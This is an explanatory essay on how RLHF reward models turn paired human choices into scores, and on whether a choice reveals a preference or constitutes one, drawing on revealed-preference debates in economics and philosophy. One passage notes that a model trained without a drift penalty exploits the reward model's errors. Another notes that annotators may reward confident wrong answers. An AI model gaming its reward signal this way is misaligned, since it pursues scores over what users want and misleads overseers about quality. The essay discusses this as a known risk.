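# Reward models: are human choices evidence of preference, or preference itself?

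## How a reward model turns choices into scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores each output of an AI system with a single number, meant to be higher for outputs that people like better. To build one, developers show annotators, who are usually paid, two answers to the same request and ask them to pick one. They train the reward model on tens of thousands of these choices, after which it can score answers no person has looked at. They then train another model, the one that will talk to the public, to produce answers with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first tried it on Atari games and control problems, and it became widely known with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. RLHF is attractive because developers don't have to write down what makes an answer good, which nobody can do for most requests.

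It is less clear what the score measures, because a reward model starts only from choices, and economists, philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how choices relate to preferences.

### One comparison, from prompt to training

Many requests have no single correct answer. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote poem A, about a fish with an ocean in her heart, and the other wrote poem B, about a fish whose three-second memory makes every lap of the bowl feel new. Suppose a developer shows both poems to an annotator, who picks A.

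Interfaces differ in how much they record beyond the choice itself. In early work on its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic had annotators use an eight-step scale from strongly A to strongly B, with no midpoint for ties. Developers commonly discard most of this detail and keep only which response the annotator preferred. Meta used the strength of preference to train the reward model for Llama 2, one of its language models, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk with scale.

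So each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen poem and a rejected poem. "Chosen" means only that the poem was picked over the other one. As Lambert points out, both answers in a pair may be right, or both wrong, and one is still labeled as chosen.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer at the end, which turns the internal representation of the whole text into one number. It scores the prompt with poem A, then the prompt with poem B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the chosen poem's score relative to the other's, by a lot if it was lower and by very little if it was already much higher.

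After that, the annotator is no longer involved. The language model being trained writes new answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from the starting model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that the scores become unreliable as the model drifts, and that without the penalty it exploits their errors. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT, whose method became standard, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

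As of 2026, human comparisons are one of several training signals. On problems with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, developers reward the model directly for getting it right, and this kind of training has grown quickly since 2024. For other problems, another AI model often compares answers or grades them against a written list of criteria. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. He also reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though the mix they use is not public. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisier than AI judgements but less biased.

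### The Bradley-Terry formula

The usual link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two poems. The probability that an annotator chooses A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where exp(r) is e to the power r, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95. Rawat notes that economists know the same expression as the binary logit model.

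The formula assumes that every answer has a hidden reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the annotator's choice as a noisy comparison of two such rewards. It recommends treating the formula as a local approximation, useful because it makes training simple. Some methods now do without a single score, but direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, still relies on the same formula. It skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

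Training also needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit a choice. The standard one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to what the annotator actually did:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the two scores are equal, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If the chosen poem scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

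Now suppose 100 choices between the goldfish poems come in, and 75 favour A. Let p be the probability that the current scores give to A. From the slope of the loss one can work out how hard each choice pushes on the gap between the scores: a choice for A widens it with force 1 − p, and a choice for B narrows it with force p. The pushes balance when 75(1 − p) = 25p, which happens at p = 0.75. The gap that yields this probability is

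r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states that minimising this loss generally moves the predicted win rates towards those in the human data. If all 100 choices had gone to A, no finite gap between the scores would have minimised the loss, so training would have kept widening it. Developers usually train on the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting. A real dataset usually has only one or a few choices on each of very many pairs, so the reward model's predictions depend on what similar prompts and answers have in common. The 75 per cent would then be an estimate based on those similarities, not a count of choices on that pair.

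The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 1.10 and 0 predict 75 per cent, and so do 101.10 and 100, or −3.90 and −5, because adding the same constant to both leaves the difference unchanged. A score of 100 is therefore no sign of a good poem. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, one could even add a different constant for every prompt without changing any prediction, so the comparisons alone can't show whether the goldfish poem is better than an answer about tax law. Reinforcement learning would also produce the same result, because all the answers to a given prompt would gain the same amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that a reward model is a proxy and not an absolute measuring device.

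With more than two options the formula becomes

P(A) = exp(β r(A)) / (sum of exp(β r(j)) over all the options j)

This is called Boltzmann choice, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose distribution of molecular energies has the same form. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every option is equally likely whatever its score, and as β grows the highest-scoring option is chosen nearly every time. With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Adding a third goldfish poem with the same score as B makes the odds 3 to 1 to 1 at β = 1, so the probability of choosing A drops from 75 per cent to 60.

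A statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the choices of annotators with a larger β as following the hidden ordering more closely. It cautions that using β this way reduces all the differences between annotators to one number that stays fixed across contexts.

A further difficulty is that a 75 per cent win rate fixes only the product of β and the score gap. An annotator with β = 1 who sees a gap of 1.10 behaves exactly like a more careless one with β = 0.5 who sees a gap of 2.20, so a narrow win may mean that the poems are close in score or that people were not paying much attention. Comparing annotators with one another helps somewhat. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a variant in which each annotator has their own precision parameter, but it still assumes that all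 the annotators are judging the same hidden score, with varying precision.

### What 75 out of 100 leaves open

Different situations could have produced the goldfish figure. One annotator may have answered all 100 times, usually preferring A but sometimes B. Or 100 people may all prefer A, but 25 of them chose B by mistake because they skimmed or clicked on the wrong side. Or 75 people may firmly prefer A and 25 firmly prefer B, and nobody made a mistake.

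The fitted gap is 1.10 in every case. Nothing in the formula or the loss distinguishes between the explanations, and more choices of the same kind would only estimate the 75 per cent more precisely. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes the general point that distinctions of this sort are not identifiable from anonymous two-way choices, which means that neither more of this data nor a better estimator can determine which explanation is right.

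Asking everyone the same question twice would help distinguish firm disagreement between people from wavering or error. People with firm preferences would repeat their answers, even if they disagreed with each other. If each choice is instead an independent draw with a 75 per cent chance of A, a person would give the same answer twice only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Repetition does less to separate wavering from error, because both produce the same 62.5 per cent in this simple version. To separate them, the developer could give people more time, or show them their answer and ask whether they stand by it. This should remove slips, but not necessarily real wavering.

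An option to abstain also adds information. Without one, another mixture gives 75: 50 people who prefer A, and 50 who don't care but have to choose and split evenly.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result, credited to Qin and colleagues, that two-way choices cannot identify the mix of preferences among differing annotators, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. For example, suppose half the annotators rank three poems A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone answered at random. The full rankings show the difference, because only two of the six possible orders appear.

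Whether minority choices are mistakes or real preferences matters once training begins to raise the score. According to Rawat, reinforcement learning aims for a model that gives each answer its probability under the starting model, multiplied by exp(r/λ) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either poem. With λ = 1, the trained model writes A three times as often as B. With λ = 0.1, the ratio is 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000 to one. This is the desired result if a quarter of the annotators chose B by mistake, but if they firmly prefer B, the model now almost never writes the poem they want. Rawat therefore warns that a score fitted to many people's pooled choices reflects a rule for aggregating them, which the developer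 may never have chosen deliberately, and is not a neutral "human preference".

Practical advice on disagreement tends to assume that researchers already know its source. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and signal when it comes from people's beliefs and experience. It suggests that researchers first decide how subjective their task is. That seems sensible, but they can't decide this from the comparisons alone. It is also hard to screen out unreliable people in advance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent.

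### Three questions about a preference

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists assumptions that RLHF inherited from older fields, including that human preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, and that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour. These assumptions belong to separate questions about what a preference is, what counts as evidence of one, and whether a system should serve it, so a person can accept the usual answer to one question and reject the usual answer to another.

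*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the risk that an annotator will reward a confident answer that is wrong. One view is that she did prefer that answer and her click is good evidence of it, but the system still should not give her confident errors. Another is that she wanted a true answer all along, so the click is poor evidence of what she wanted, and the system should discount it and give her true answers. On both views, simply raising the answer's score is a mistake, but they differ on what went wrong and therefore on what a developer should fix.

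There are three competing views of what a preference is and what choices can reveal about it. On the behavioural view, which economists developed as revealed preference theory, a preference is just a pattern in a person's actual or possible choices. On the mental-state view, a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause choices, and the choices are evidence for it. On the construction view, people form many of their preferences only as they answer a question about them.

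## The view that preference is a pattern in choice

Economists developed the behavioural view to get rid of something they couldn't measure. They had long explained purchases by supposing that people buy whatever gives them the most utility, an inner quantity of satisfaction. By the 1930s many economists had given up on amounts of utility and assumed only that people rank baskets of goods by preference. But a ranking in somebody's head is no easier to observe. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how the American economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to remove the ranking too, with the aim of "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis". Samuelson wanted to predict how purchases respond to prices and incomes using only conditions on the purchases themselves.

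### The weak axiom

The basic idea, as Da Silva and Bonini (2026) present it in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, is that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the bundle she bought. Economists now call Samuelson's condition on such purchases the weak axiom of revealed preference. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, states roughly that if a consumer buys bundle B when bundle C is available, then B must be unavailable whenever she buys C.

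Suppose a woman has £10 a week for coffee and buns and spends all of it. In week 1 a coffee costs £2 and a bun £1. In week 2 the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 coffees and 4 buns. Whether she satisfies the axiom depends on what she bought in week 1.

| Bundle | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 coffee, 8 buns | £10 | £17 |
| 4 coffees, 2 buns | £10 | £8 |
| 2 coffees, 4 buns | £8 | £10 |

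If she bought 1 coffee and 8 buns in week 1, when 2 coffees and 4 buns would have cost her only £8, she revealed a preference for the first bundle over the second. In week 2 she bought the second bundle, but the first then cost £17, more than she could afford, so her choices satisfy the axiom.

If instead she bought 4 coffees and 2 buns in week 1, she again passed over 2 coffees and 4 buns. But in week 2 she bought 2 coffees and 4 buns when she could have had her old bundle for £8. Each bundle counts as preferred to the other, which violates the axiom. She bought less coffee even though it had become cheaper. She may have gone off coffee, or had a friend to stay who likes buns. The axiom doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that only prices and income changed between the two weeks.

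The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it doesn't rule out circular choices. An annotator who picks poem A over B, B over C and C over A doesn't contradict herself on any pair, but no set of scores can put every chosen poem above the one it beat. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out circles of any length, and so showed exactly when economists may use a ranking. With this addition, as Beck explains, Samuelson's approach had the same consequences for consumer demand as the theory of rankings it was meant to replace.

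### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem shows that if a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, they can be described by a utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that she always chooses the available option with the highest number. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases.

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water and tea over water, and chooses tea when all three are on offer. If we assign utilities of 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water, her choices maximise utility. They also do so if we assign 300, 2 and −5, because the numbers represent only the order of her choices. The proof holds whether or not she consulted any numbers when choosing.

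Theorems of this sort also exist for choices under uncertainty, where they yield probabilities as well as utilities. Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, gives the example of Eve, who assigns utility 100 to hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 to a Beyoncé song. She thinks the top card of a deck has a 25 per cent chance of being a diamond. One gamble gives her Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. The reverse gamble has an expected utility of 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 80 = 85. The model therefore ranks Aerosmith for certain first, then the gamble worth 95, the gamble worth 85, and Beyoncé for certain. This ranking predicts what Eve would choose from any of the eleven menus that contain two or more of these options. Utilities of 10 for Aerosmith and 0 for Beyoncé would predict the same choices.

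On the behavioural view, Eve's preferences are just such a table of menus and choices. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Vredenburgh quotes, calls the idea that a person chooses an option because its utility is higher the "Causal Utility Fallacy". He holds that we assign the option a higher utility because the person chooses it.

The utility function is still useful because economists rarely see someone choose from every menu. They fit a function to the choices they have observed and use it to predict choices from other menus. A reward model does much the same when it scores answers nobody has compared. Unlike a standard utility function, the Bradley-Terry model allows for noise and can be fitted to choices that form a cycle, but the behavioural reading is easy to apply to it too. On that reading, the gap of 1.10 between the goldfish poems is shorthand for the fact that three quarters of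 the choices went to A.

### Which choices count

On this view, a preference could be a pattern in the choices a person has made or in those she would make. If only actual choices count, preferences are publicly observable, but people have very few of them. Hausman (2023), a philosopher and long-standing critic of the view, remarks in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, and that this implies nothing about which he prefers. Counting only actual choices would also imply that an annotator who has compared two poems has no preference about any poem written since, though a reward model has to score those newer poems.

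Most defenders therefore include hypothetical choices. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes the behavioural view as holding, roughly, that to prefer one outcome to another is to choose it, or to be someone who would choose it, when faced with both. On this view, a reward model's score is a prediction that a developer can check by showing people the pair. For a behaviourist, whether the 25 people who picked poem B slipped or firmly prefer it depends on further choices, such as whether they would pick B again after a second look.

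A drawback of appealing to hypothetical choices is that nobody observes them. Hausman objects that a hypothetical choice is a prediction of a choice, not a choice. He also points to preferences over things that no individual gets to choose. A voter marks her ballot because of who she wants to win, but she doesn't get to pick the winner. One can still ask what she would choose if it were up to her alone, but that choice is remote from anything she will ever do.

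Vredenburgh offers a way to ground such claims by treating a preference as a disposition, or a rule of behaviour that leads someone to choose the same option across contexts of a certain type. Fragility is a disposition too. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and we can know this without knowing much about the structure of glass. Similarly, a person can be disposed to choose tea over coffee in the evening, whatever in her produces this.

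### Why someone would hold it

Psychologists largely abandoned behaviourism decades ago, but economists did not, as Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, which argues against behaviourism. Its most provocative defence in economics is an essay by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). Most recent defenders are behaviourists about preference in economics without believing that minds are unreal or unfit for science. An economist who holds this milder view can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean that she likes it more.

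The simplest argument for this view is that economists mostly have data on choices, and they can describe a pattern in choices from that data. If a preference is instead something behind the choices, they need a further inference to identify it, and that inference can be wrong.

Thoma puts more weight on being able to leave psychology out. People act from habit, impulse, obligation or long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about how each of these works. An economic model that assumes a particular mental process stops applying when the process is different, or when psychologists change their minds about it. A model of consistent choice doesn't depend on the process, and researchers have used such models successfully on rats, pigeons and monkeys. Annotators also decide in different ways. One may read both poems twice, another go by feel and a third follow the written guidelines, and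 the developer can fit the same formula to all three.

Leaving psychology out may even improve an explanation. Vredenburgh's example is a model of segregation that Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two groups of agents live on a grid. If the share of an agent's neighbours who belong to its own group is below a threshold, the agent moves to the nearest empty cell where the share would meet the threshold. When the groups are about equal in size and have the same threshold, the pattern stays random if the threshold is below one third and becomes segregated if it is above one third. The threshold determines only whether an agent stays or moves, so the model explains the outcome equally well whether an agent moves out of fear or out of habit. Vredenburgh argues that this explanation is causal because changing the threshold changes the outcome. She grants that it is a toy model, but she needs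 only one good case to show that dispositions to choose can explain something.

Clarke thinks the dispute depends on what economists are trying to find out. He compares it to asking why a politician caught COVID-19. An immunologist would study his lungs, an epidemiologist would trace who infected him, and a sociologist might ask how his politics affected the precautions he took. None of them studies every cause. Similarly, an economist who wants to know how a tax changes purchases may not need to study the mental steps in between. This is a good defence of ignoring mental states for some purposes, but it doesn't establish that preferences are nothing more than choices.

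The view is also morally attractive because it respects what people do. If preference is choice, no expert can correctly say that a person really prefers something she persistently turns down. But the definition alone is no reason to defer to people's choices. One can hold that a smoker's preference just is her pattern of buying cigarettes and still think she would be better off without them.

### The last apple

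Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued against the idea that choices could be consistent or inconsistent in themselves. In a 1993 article, "Internal Consistency of Choice", he describes a dinner guest who is offered a basket with one apple and takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. Had there been two apples, he would have taken one. This violates the weak axiom, because he could choose between an apple and nothing in both cases but chose differently. Yet there is nothing wrong with his reasoning, since a norm of politeness made the number of apples matter to him.

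People can also learn something from the options they are offered. In another of Sen's cases, someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. He doesn't want the cocaine, but the offer changes his mind about tea because of what he learns about the acquaintance. Sen concludes that one can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

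A behaviourist can reply by describing the options more carefully. In one case the guest could take the last apple, and in the other he could take an apple and leave one for somebody else. Described this way, the options differ, so his choices are consistent.

It is hard to decide how much detail to include when describing an option. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, imagines someone choosing an apple over a banana. She may have wanted to leave the banana for someone else, or she may like taking things from the left, where the apple was. She may even prefer taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris. If the description can include every such detail, the same option never comes up twice, so no choices could violate the axiom. Economists usually avoid this by describing options only as bundles of goods, but then they can't account for people who care about manners. Hudík, in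 *When x Becomes x′*, argues that whether an option remains the same from one moment to the next depends on how the chooser perceives it, so no description of a choice is purely objective.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) proposes a rule for when to stop adding detail to the description of an option. The description should fit what the person believes about her options and include any feature she perceives whose presence or absence would change her choice. For the guest who declines the last apple, it should include "last", because his choice depends on it, but not "on a Monday" if he would do the same on Tuesday. This makes a redescription testable. An economist who includes "last" has to predict that the guest will take the apple once somebody adds a second one.

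Thoma's rule handles Sen's case well, but it may distinguish more options than we want. Suppose annotators tend to pick whichever poem is on the left of the screen. Position then changes their choices, so "poem A on the left" and "poem A on the right" are different options under the rule. A developer would rather treat position as a distortion and average it out. The economists Salant and Rubinstein call a circumstance a "frame" if it affects choice only through procedure or psychology, and they warn against applying the term to circumstances that matter to a rational assessment. In their example, a matchmaker assesses the same man differently for different women, since each match is a different outcome. By that standard, a poem's position on the screen is a frame, but an apple's being the last one is not. That seems right in both cases, but it rests on a judgement about which circumstances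 are relevant, since in each case we observe only that a feature of the situation changed what people picked.

### What the chooser believed

In another of Thoma's cases, which Beck retells, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado cream. An economist who concluded that she prefers to eat wasabi by the spoonful would predict her later choices badly. Hausman concludes more generally that preferences lead to choices only in combination with beliefs, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed. Partly for this reason, he calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable".

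Belief also comes in degrees. Schwarz asks what happens if someone merely suspects that the apple in front of her is made of wax. With numbers added to his example, an apple is worth 10 to her, a banana 6 and a wax apple nothing. If she thinks there is an even chance that the apple is wax, taking it is worth 5 on average, so she takes the banana. Another person, who is certain that the apple is real but values apples at only 5, makes the same choice, although the first person prefers apples to bananas and the second prefers bananas to apples. The problem resembles the one with β, the rationality parameter, where a careless annotator with a wide gap between scores behaves like a careful one with a narrow gap.

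Leonard Savage proved that a person's probabilities and utilities can both be derived from a rich enough pattern of choices between bets, provided the person satisfies Savage's axioms. Somebody also has to decide how to describe the bets. Annotators comparing two answers don't supply such a pattern of choices.

Thoma partly concedes the belief objection. In her second paper she accepts what she calls a limited mentalism, on which the theorist must take the person's beliefs into account when listing the options. So Sam chose what she took to be a spoonful of avocado. Preference is still choice, but between options as the chooser understands them, and the theorist need not say what motivated the choice. Thoma argues that this fits how economists already work and leaves the reasons for the behavioural view intact.

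Hausman answers with an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which two men eat at the pizzeria Bella Napoli. One prefers it to its rival, Pizza Vesuvio, while the other would rather have gone to Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. On Thoma's account they haven't made the same choice, because the second man believed he had no alternative, but an observer would see both men walk into the same restaurant. Hausman adds that finding out what people believe ordinarily relies on assumptions about what they want.

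The wording of the rule also needs care. Schwarz describes someone who knows that one cup holds water and another holds petrol, but mistakes one for the other and takes the petrol. The descriptions "a cup of water" and "a cup of petrol" fit her beliefs about what is on offer, but they imply that she prefers petrol. One has to describe the option she took as the particular cup that she believed held water.

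Thoma's concession saves the definition, I would say the critics' own examples suggest, only by giving up much of the claim to public evidence.

The choices in the pizzeria and cups examples look the same to an onlooker whatever the chooser has in mind. This matters for a reward model because a training pair contains the text of two answers and no record of what the annotator believed about them. If she picked a confident answer that she wrongly believed was correct, then on Thoma's account the option she chose was "an answer I believe is correct". A developer who reads her click as a preference for the text itself makes the same mistake as the economist who concludes that Sam likes wasabi.

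### The critique in *Ergo*

In a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, Beck replies to this whole revival. The paper separates three things called revealed preference theory: a set of tools for fitting utility functions to choices, a rule that economists should use no evidence except choices, and the claim that preferences are nothing but patterns in choice. Beck argues against the third.

He begins with behaviourism's supposed advantages. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, as a mousetrap is whatever catches mice. Like behaviourists, they can leave the inner workings to psychologists and apply one theory to people who decide in different ways. So the wish to leave psychology out gives no reason to prefer behaviourism to functionalism. This seems correct, and it removes a good part of the positive case for behaviourism.

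Thoma argues that functionalism is inadequate. Suppose a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make her choices consistent, a theorist must give her preferences over options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting". But on the day she drank coffee, she never thought about meetings and just wanted a coffee. Thoma concludes that people don't usually have the fine-grained preferences of decision theory as states of mind, and that it is simpler to treat these preferences as descriptions of behaviour.

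Beck replies that the preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on some days and tea on others, whether or not she is aware of all of it. He then supposes that an economist observes her only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observation, but it misdescribes the mechanism and will wrongly predict coffee on the morning of her next meeting. This is a serious problem for anyone who identifies preference with actual choices. It is less of one for Thoma or Vredenburgh, who can say that the function is false because she would choose tea before a meeting.

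Beck also doubts that Thoma's rule for describing options keeps motives out. If a feature changes what someone chooses, the obvious explanation is that she cares about it, so a list of the features that change her choices is in effect a list of what motivates her. Thoma could answer that one can compile the list by varying the features and watching what she chooses, without a theory of why they matter. Beck's objection is then partly about words, as he partly concedes when he says that people following either proposal would look for the same information. But it does weaken the claim that the rule avoids motives.

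His other main objection concerns causes. Economists often say that people choose things because of their preferences, and if the preference is the choice, this explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replied that the objection assumes too narrow an idea of explanation. Others have suggested that one choice can explain another, in the sense that changing the first would change the second. Beck tests this on someone who takes coffee over tea, and who would also take a coin toss that might win her coffee over one that might win her tea. If somebody forces her to take the tea, her choice between the coin tosses stays the same, because whatever made her want coffee is still there, and one would have to change that to change both choices.

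The argument works against treating single choices as causes, but Schelling's thresholds are dispositions, and changing a disposition does mean changing whatever produces it. Beck anticipates this reply and asks how the behaviourist would then differ from a functionalist. There may be very little difference. Clarke starts from functionalism and reaches a similar point, arguing that functionalist hypotheses reduce to claims about inputs and outputs unless functionalists restrict what counts as a mental variable, and that these restrictions carry their own risks.

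Beck's example of a Christmas fair, also taken from Guala, is harder for a behaviourist to answer. Tony gives no money to the fair because he believes that none of his neighbours will, and he regrets that it won't take place. Vince gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist can say that they differ in what they would do if the neighbours started giving. But Tony's regret is good evidence of what he would do even before any neighbour gives. That is easy to explain if regret is evidence of the motive behind his choice, while a behaviourist who declines to talk about motives has no comparably simple explanation.

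So the tools are still usable, as Beck says. The definition is defensible in its dispositional form, provided that its defenders include beliefs in their descriptions of the options and accept that their view is then close to functionalism. The rule that only choices count as evidence is not defensible, but defenders of the definition don't need it. As Clarke observes, psychological evidence can help to test a claim that is purely about what someone would choose from each menu. For example, an annotator's stated reason for picking an answer, or her dismay on learning that the answer was false, can help a developer predict what she would pick next time, even if the developer thinks that her preference consists only in what she would pick.

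## The view that preference is a state of mind

On the mental-state view, a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause a person's choices. People explain each other's behaviour this way all the time. Dietrich and List give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. We say that he wanted coffee and believed Starbucks had some and his office didn't. Decision theory gives the same kind of explanation, but assigns numbers to the wants and beliefs.

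Defenders of the view agree that such states exist. They disagree a great deal about what they are.

### Preferences and electrons

Dietrich and List argue from how other sciences treat things nobody can see. Physicists see the droplets that form along an electron's path through a cloud chamber, but not the electron itself. They believe in electrons because their best theories couldn't be true without them. Dietrich and List call the things that must exist for a theory to be true its ontological commitments. The Higgs boson was an ontological commitment of the standard theory of particle physics long before anyone detected one.

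Their argument has three premises. The best theories of economic decision-making are committed to relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. In a normal science, scientists provisionally accept as real whatever their best theories are committed to, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. And economics is a normal science. So economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

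Dietrich and List argue that a mental state is at least partly a matter of what it does for a person. A belief represents how things are and a preference moves her to act, so we have reason to call anything that moves her to act a preference. This is their reply to someone who accepts that a utility function corresponds to something real but denies that this thing is mental.

An economist can use only choices as evidence for a theory about something else, just as archaeologists use pots and pans as evidence of how people lived. But the same choices often fit several explanations. In a variant of Sen's dinner party, a guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium one. When he is offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. He may be following a rule of politeness, want his host's approval, or have complicated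 preferences about apples eaten in company. Dietrich and List think there is a fact about which explanation is right, because the explanations predict different answers if somebody asks him, and different behaviour elsewhere. For example, a guest who only wants approval might take the large apple when nobody is looking.

A behaviourist can dispute the premise about commitments. Dietrich and List allow that when someone chooses with perfect consistency among options she fully understands, her preference ordering and her choices match one to one, so the ordering adds nothing. Physicists also use frictionless planes in good theories without believing that such planes exist. Dietrich and List can reply that a volcano is real even if a theory simplifies it, but they then need a reason to think that a utility function simplifies something real, rather than being a useful fiction like the frictionless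 plane. The guest's own account of his reasons would provide one. The argument is therefore most convincing where economists already consider evidence beyond choices.

The view that preference is a state of mind gives little support to treating a reward model's score as a measure of a real mental state. The Bradley-Terry formula requires the score, but hardly anyone thinks the formula is the best theory of how people judge poems. One can believe that annotators have real preferences and still doubt that the score measures them.

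One can explain choices by mental states without studying the brain. Suppose a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. One could try to trace the path from the smell through the cat's neurons to its muscles. But it is simpler to say that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen, and this explanation also predicts that the cat will go to the living room if it smells food there. Dietrich and List accept that everything mental depends on something physical, but they deny that the physical explanation is always better. A programming error, for example, explains a software crash better than the movements of electrons do. They think that Gul and Pesendorfer, who argued for "mindless economics", often confused the mental with the physical and made a case only for a "brainless" economics.

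### Hausman's total comparative evaluation

Hausman argues that the mental state that fits the way economists use the word "preference" is a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is an evaluation because it ranks options in a way that influences choice, and subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them. It is comparative because a preference, unlike a want, always involves at least two things. Someone can want both tea and coffee but can't prefer each to the other.

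The most important word in Hausman's account is "total", which means that a preference includes everything that bears on a person's choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. If a woman goes to a dull party because she promised to, then on this account she preferred to go, even though in ordinary speech she may say that she would have preferred to stay at home. Hausman derives this from economists' assumption that people never knowingly pass over an available option they prefer. If a preference ranking left out promises, it couldn't determine what people with promises to keep will do.

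A total ranking differs from a partial one, such as Jill's ranking of options by how much she would enjoy them or by how much they would benefit her uncle. A total ranking needn't be selfish or carefully considered. Abigail can prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while believing that the result won't affect her interests at all, and parts of her ranking may be whims that she would give up as soon as she thought about them.

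The philosopher Erik Angner objected that Hausman's view makes preference far too intellectual, because nobody weighs every relevant consideration for every option. Hausman agrees that nobody does, and regards a complete and consistent ranking as an idealisation. He thinks it is close enough to the truth when somebody is choosing from a shortlist of cars she knows well, and says economists don't have to explain how people could produce such a ranking in general.

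Hausman's point about preferences over things a person doesn't get to choose applies to game theory as well as voting. If one player moves first and another then picks the outcome, the first player's strategy depends on how she ranks outcomes that only her opponent can pick. Some behaviourists appeal to what she would choose if the choice were hers, but Hausman answers that if her disposition to choose depends on her beliefs, it is already a mental state.

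On his account, a developer could infer an annotator's preference perfectly from her click and still have the wrong quantity for a reward model. Suppose she finds poem A more moving but picks B because her instructions tell her to favour humour and she wants to keep her job. Her total evaluation favours picking B, but the developer may have wanted to know which poem she would rather read, which is a partial ranking.

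### Clarke's dilemma

Dietrich and List rely on functionalism, which identifies mental states by their causal roles. Clarke returns to Eve's taste for Aerosmith to argue that functionalists face a dilemma. A functionalist says that some physical feature of Eve plays the role of her utility for Aerosmith. It would be higher if she had spent time with Aerosmith fans. When it is high, she chooses Aerosmith, gets excited when the song comes on, and is disappointed if she takes a gamble that fails to deliver it.

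Clarke begins with a simpler, two-step hypothesis, in which Eve's past company determines her utilities and her utilities determine what she chooses from a menu. This implies a one-step claim, that her past company and the menu determine her choice. Less obviously, the one-step claim nearly implies the two-step hypothesis, because company can affect Eve's choice only by changing something inside her. We can group all the bodily states that time with Aerosmith fans would produce, call being in any of them "having a utility of 100 for Aerosmith", and do the same for other kinds of company. The utilities now sit between company and choice, as the functionalist wanted, but we got them merely by relabelling bodily states.

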